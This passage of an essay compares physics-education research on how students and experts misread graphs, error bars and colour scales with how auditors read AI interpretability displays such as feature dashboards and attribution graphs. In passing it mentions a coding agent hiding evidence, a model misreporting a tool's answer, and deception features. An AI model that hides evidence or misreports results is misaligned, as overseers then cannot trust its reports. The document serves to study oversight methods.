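The physicists often cited features that the text did not mention, such as a "before and after situation". But when Chi and colleagues had eight graduate students and eight novices circle the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the graduate students almost always chose words that the novices had also chosen. Experts apparently notice the same things as beginners and then draw further conclusions from them. An auditor with this skill would treat a dashboard label as a clue and work out what else could make the feature fire. Physicists can draw such conclusions because mechanics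 gives them laws to apply.

These groups were small, and only two physicists and two novices took part in the spoken-aloud tests. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting with three introductory classes and got results that contrast with the original ones, so the original eight undergraduates may not represent beginners in general. The change from novice to expert is also gradual. One fourth-year student in the 1981 research sorted problems by physical law but still divided the force problems by the objects in them.

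Surface features still affect experts' judgments. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on the underlying principles, but they clearly did worse when the problems looked alike. Elby's account of learning would predict this, because in it people who become experts reorganise their everyday ideas and discard few of them, so an expert still has the habit of reading pictures literally. Auditors might therefore read familiar displays well and still be misled by unfamiliar ones.

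### What experts do with a graph

Some people misread a graph of something they have just watched. van Zee and McDermott (1987), in *Investigation of Student Difficulties with Graphical Representations in Physics*, interviewed nine undergraduates who had nearly finished their first quarter of physics and ten school science teachers on a summer course. Participants watched a ball roll along a track and sketched graphs of its position, velocity and acceleration over time. One track had a level section, a downward slope and another level section, all equally long. On the slope the ball speeds up, so its position follows

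x = v₀t + ½at²,

where v₀ is its speed at the top of the slope, a is its acceleration, and x and t are the distance and time from there. The graph of position should curve upwards in the middle. Many people drew a straight line instead, which copies the straight slope of the track. When 116 physics students did the task in writing, almost half made this mistake. About 40 per cent drew the last part of the graph parallel to the first, apparently because both parts of the track were level, although the ball was moving faster at the end.

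Van Zee and McDermott called people "experts" if they could draw acceptable graphs for every track, and some of the teachers did not qualify. The experts usually began by marking the points of the track on the vertical axis, while the others began by drawing a line. Auditors could copy the experts' habit by working out what each axis and colour measures before they look for a bright cell. But because the researchers defined expertise by success, the interviews cannot show that the habit caused the success.

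Eye-tracking research gives broader support. Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011) combined results from 819 experts, 187 people of intermediate skill and 893 novices who looked at visual displays in various fields. Experts looked more often than the others at the parts that mattered for the task, and their glances were shorter. This should protect them from striking but irrelevant details if they know which parts matter. Radiologists have learned where on a scan to look for a tumour, but nobody can yet tell an auditor which of a million features in an AI system to check for signs of deception.

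Kohl and Finkelstein interviewed experts and beginners in physics as they solved problems with several kinds of representation, including pictures, and found the two groups' use of these representations "surprisingly similar in some ways".

### When help gets in the way

A legend, tutorial or worked example could help auditors who misread a display, but expertise reversal is a reason for some caution, since such aids can hinder people who no longer need them. *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare's plays. Novices learned better with explanations and a modern English translation of each line, but Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone. Researchers usually attribute the effect to experts wasting effort on information they don't need and on relating it to what they already know.

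This is probably a minor risk for AI auditors at present. In much of this research, an "expert" is someone who has already learned the particular material, so an auditor with 20 years in software may still be a beginner with attribution graphs. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, experts in neural networks did not read feature visualisations significantly better than other people. The risk would be higher for people who use the same dashboard every day, and a designer could reduce it by letting them hide the explanations.

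### Misreading in one's own field

Scientists draw error bars around an average to show how uncertain it is, but many of them misread the bars. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) reports a study in which 473 psychologists, neuroscientists and medical researchers who had published in journals tried to adjust a figure until two averages with error bars were just far enough apart for the difference to be statistically significant. It concludes that many leading researchers have "severe misconceptions" about what the bars mean.

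The eye goes to whether the bars overlap, and it is tempting to take bars that just touch as the threshold of significance. Suppose two averages come from separate, large groups and each has a standard error of s. The standard error of the difference between them is √2 × s, so the difference becomes significant at the usual level when it reaches

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s.

What a reader should see at that point depends on the kind of bar:

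| The bar shows | Length on each side of the average | Bars at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1s | About 0.8s apart |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.96s | Overlapping by about 1.1s |

Someone who judges by whether the bars touch will be too lenient with standard errors and too strict with confidence intervals. If both averages come from the same people, measured twice, neither kind of bar is enough to judge the difference, because the answer also depends on how closely each person's two measurements agree, which the bars do not show. The respondents did not adequately distinguish the two kinds of bar, and they overlooked the importance of whether the averages were independent. They made these mistakes despite having a settled statistical theory and plenty of practice with such figures.

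Colour can hide what a medically trained reader is looking for. Doctors examining simulated blood flow in the heart's arteries look for places where the blood drags only weakly on the artery wall, which can be a sign of disease. The usual display colours the wall with a rainbow scale in which red marks the strongest drag, so the most noticeable colour marks the wrong places. Twenty-one medical students at Harvard searched such images for the weak spots, some with the rainbow scale and the others with a scale that ran from red for the weakest drag to black for the strongest. Those with the red and black scale found about 47 per cent more weak spots on flat diagrams and about 82 per cent more on three-dimensional models. Students with the rainbow scale were no less confident that they had found all the weak spots.

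Nearly all the specialists and research staff who advised on the display's design had preferred the rainbow colour scale, mainly because they were used to it. They rejected a grey scale because they took any black-and-white image for a raw scan such as an X-ray. Their experience led them to misread the image, much as Podolefsky's students read a light wave's curve as a shape after seeing a similar curve used for a string.

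The artery experiment only partly tests experts, because its participants were medical students, not practising doctors, and the display was new to them. The students also overlooked the weak spots rather than forming false beliefs about them. The error-bar result is better evidence of false beliefs among experts. Training therefore does not justify assuming that an auditor has read a display correctly.

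### Auditors rarely have an answer key

A student who thinks a speed graph shows the two cars meeting will probably lose a mark and be told why. Physicists agree on the right answer, and not only for easy questions. When Chi's two physicists named the basic approach to each of 20 problems, they seemed to disagree on only three, and those disagreements arose from what one of them called problems in which friction takes energy away. The interpretability researchers who sorted features for DECODE disagreed about how strict to be, and they had no accepted theory of language models they could use to settle who was right.

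Auditors also get less feedback than students. If an auditor wrongly clears a coding agent of hiding evidence, nobody may ever see the agent do it again, and the auditor will keep trusting the same red cells. An exhaustive check exposed Ameisen and colleagues' labelling mistakes in arithmetic, but few subjects can be checked exhaustively.

Settled theories can cause mistakes too. Pupils picture a photon as a ball partly because they have learned classical mechanics. An auditor without a theory may be less committed to each interpretation, although Kaur's data scientists and Colin's participants were confident even where they did badly.

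Auditors' lack of an answer key probably causes few misreadings, but it makes them more likely to last. The argument for this is strong, but the evidence is only indirect, because no experiment has compared auditors who learn whether their judgements were correct with auditors who do not.

### Everyday psychology in place of everyday mechanics

Students come to physics with years of experience of pushing, throwing and riding things. One student van Zee and McDermott interviewed drew a ball's acceleration as rising steadily on a slope, when it was constant. The student explained, "I used to race cars a lot so I know what that feeling is." But a driver cannot tell from the feeling of speeding up whether the acceleration is growing. Others who made the same mistake generally rated their confidence between 7 and 10 out of 10.

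Words such as "attention", "honesty" and "guilt" in AI displays encourage auditors to apply their lifetime of experience with people to the system. If a colleague knows the right figure and reports another, we suspect a lie. Anthropic's investigators at first considered the same explanation when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's answer.

In Elby's view, such everyday ideas cause trouble only when a situation prompts people to use an unsuitable one. Everyday psychology may even be useful for understanding language models, because they learn from text written by people. Knowing how flatterers talk helps people predict what a flattering chatbot will write. Thinking of a photon as a ball also works up to a point, but physicists know where that picture fails and can teach students where. Nobody has established where everyday psychology stops working for language models.

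Everyday psychology therefore probably makes auditors misread some displays, particularly those with labels that name a state of mind. The evidence consists of single cases and the behaviour of an AI agent that trusted answers that had been shifted towards "honesty". Researchers could test this explanation by showing two groups of auditors the same dashboard, labelled "deception" for one group and "statements that contradict earlier text" for the other, and asking both what the model will do next. Any difference between the groups' predictions would be due to the wording.

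### Auditors can test what they think a picture means

An auditor with access to a model can switch off a feature, strengthen it or change the prompt, and then see whether the model behaves as they expected from the picture. This is the best reason to think auditors could do better than students.

But students can make checks too, and these don't always help. Elby classified the answers of 67 high school students who had already done a series of lab exercises with motion detectors, and 18 of them still made at least one of the two mistakes on the speed graph. The people who copied the shape of the track onto their graphs had just watched the ball roll down it. Seeing the real thing corrects a misreading only if the person notices that it conflicts with what they believed.

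An auditor's check also has to be one that a wrong interpretation would fail. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a feature responds to deception or only to the word "secret". A text about a man who keeps a secret from his wife would make the feature fire in either case, so the auditor learns nothing from it. A story about a lie that never uses the word is more informative. If a deception feature would fire on it 90 per cent of the time and a "secret" feature 10 per cent of the time, then after seeing it fire the auditor should believe in the deception feature with probability

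(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Researchers have caught real mistakes by experimenting on models. Ronge and colleagues, for example, found that a supposed coffee feature fired on "coffin". But experiments can also mislead, as they did with the AI agent that pursued false confessions. Outside auditors may not have the access they need to run experiments, and people who have it may settle for a ready-made chart, as many of the practitioners Kaur studied seem to have done.

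Auditors who can intervene on the system are less likely to persist in a misreading, at least if they design good checks and have time to run them. The evidence comes from researchers studying their own tools. It is reasonable to expect the same benefit in a professional audit, but no study has measured how often auditors run such checks or how often the checks change their minds.

### Misleading pictures can stay in use

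Elby offers one reason for optimism about pictures in general. A picture whose most striking feature suggests the wrong thing will fool people, so its makers will presumably use it less. The pictures that remain in use will then mostly be ones where people can take that feature literally and not be misled. For example, a thick curved line on a road sign means that the road curves. In the usual diagram of an electric charge, arrows spread out from a central dot, and a viewer who sees something flowing outwards has a helpful way to think about the charge and its field.

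Interpretability displays have had little time to go through this process. Anthropic's researchers introduced their attribution graphs in 2025, and new tools keep appearing. One of them, SAEfarer, helps people explore the features of text classifiers. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how it ranks features by their relationship to the model's predictions and errors. A user could easily assume that the top-ranked feature causes the errors, when the two may only occur together. If Elby is right, displays that lead to this kind of mistake should be more common in new tools than in old ones.

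People stop using a misleading picture only if they find out that it misled them, and often they don't. The rainbow scale became standard in medical publications even though its most noticeable colour falls on the wrong part of the artery. Specialists were reluctant to give it up even after reading about its faults. Error bars and slanted drawings of the Earth's orbit also remain in use. People tend to choose displays that they like or know, whether or not they read them accurately.

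Today's auditors are probably more likely to misread interpretability displays because the displays are new, but it would be unwise to expect time alone to solve the problem. The rainbow scale is a clear counterexample to Elby's argument. An experiment that counted how many weak spots people found with each display finally persuaded the doctors involved to accept a different one.
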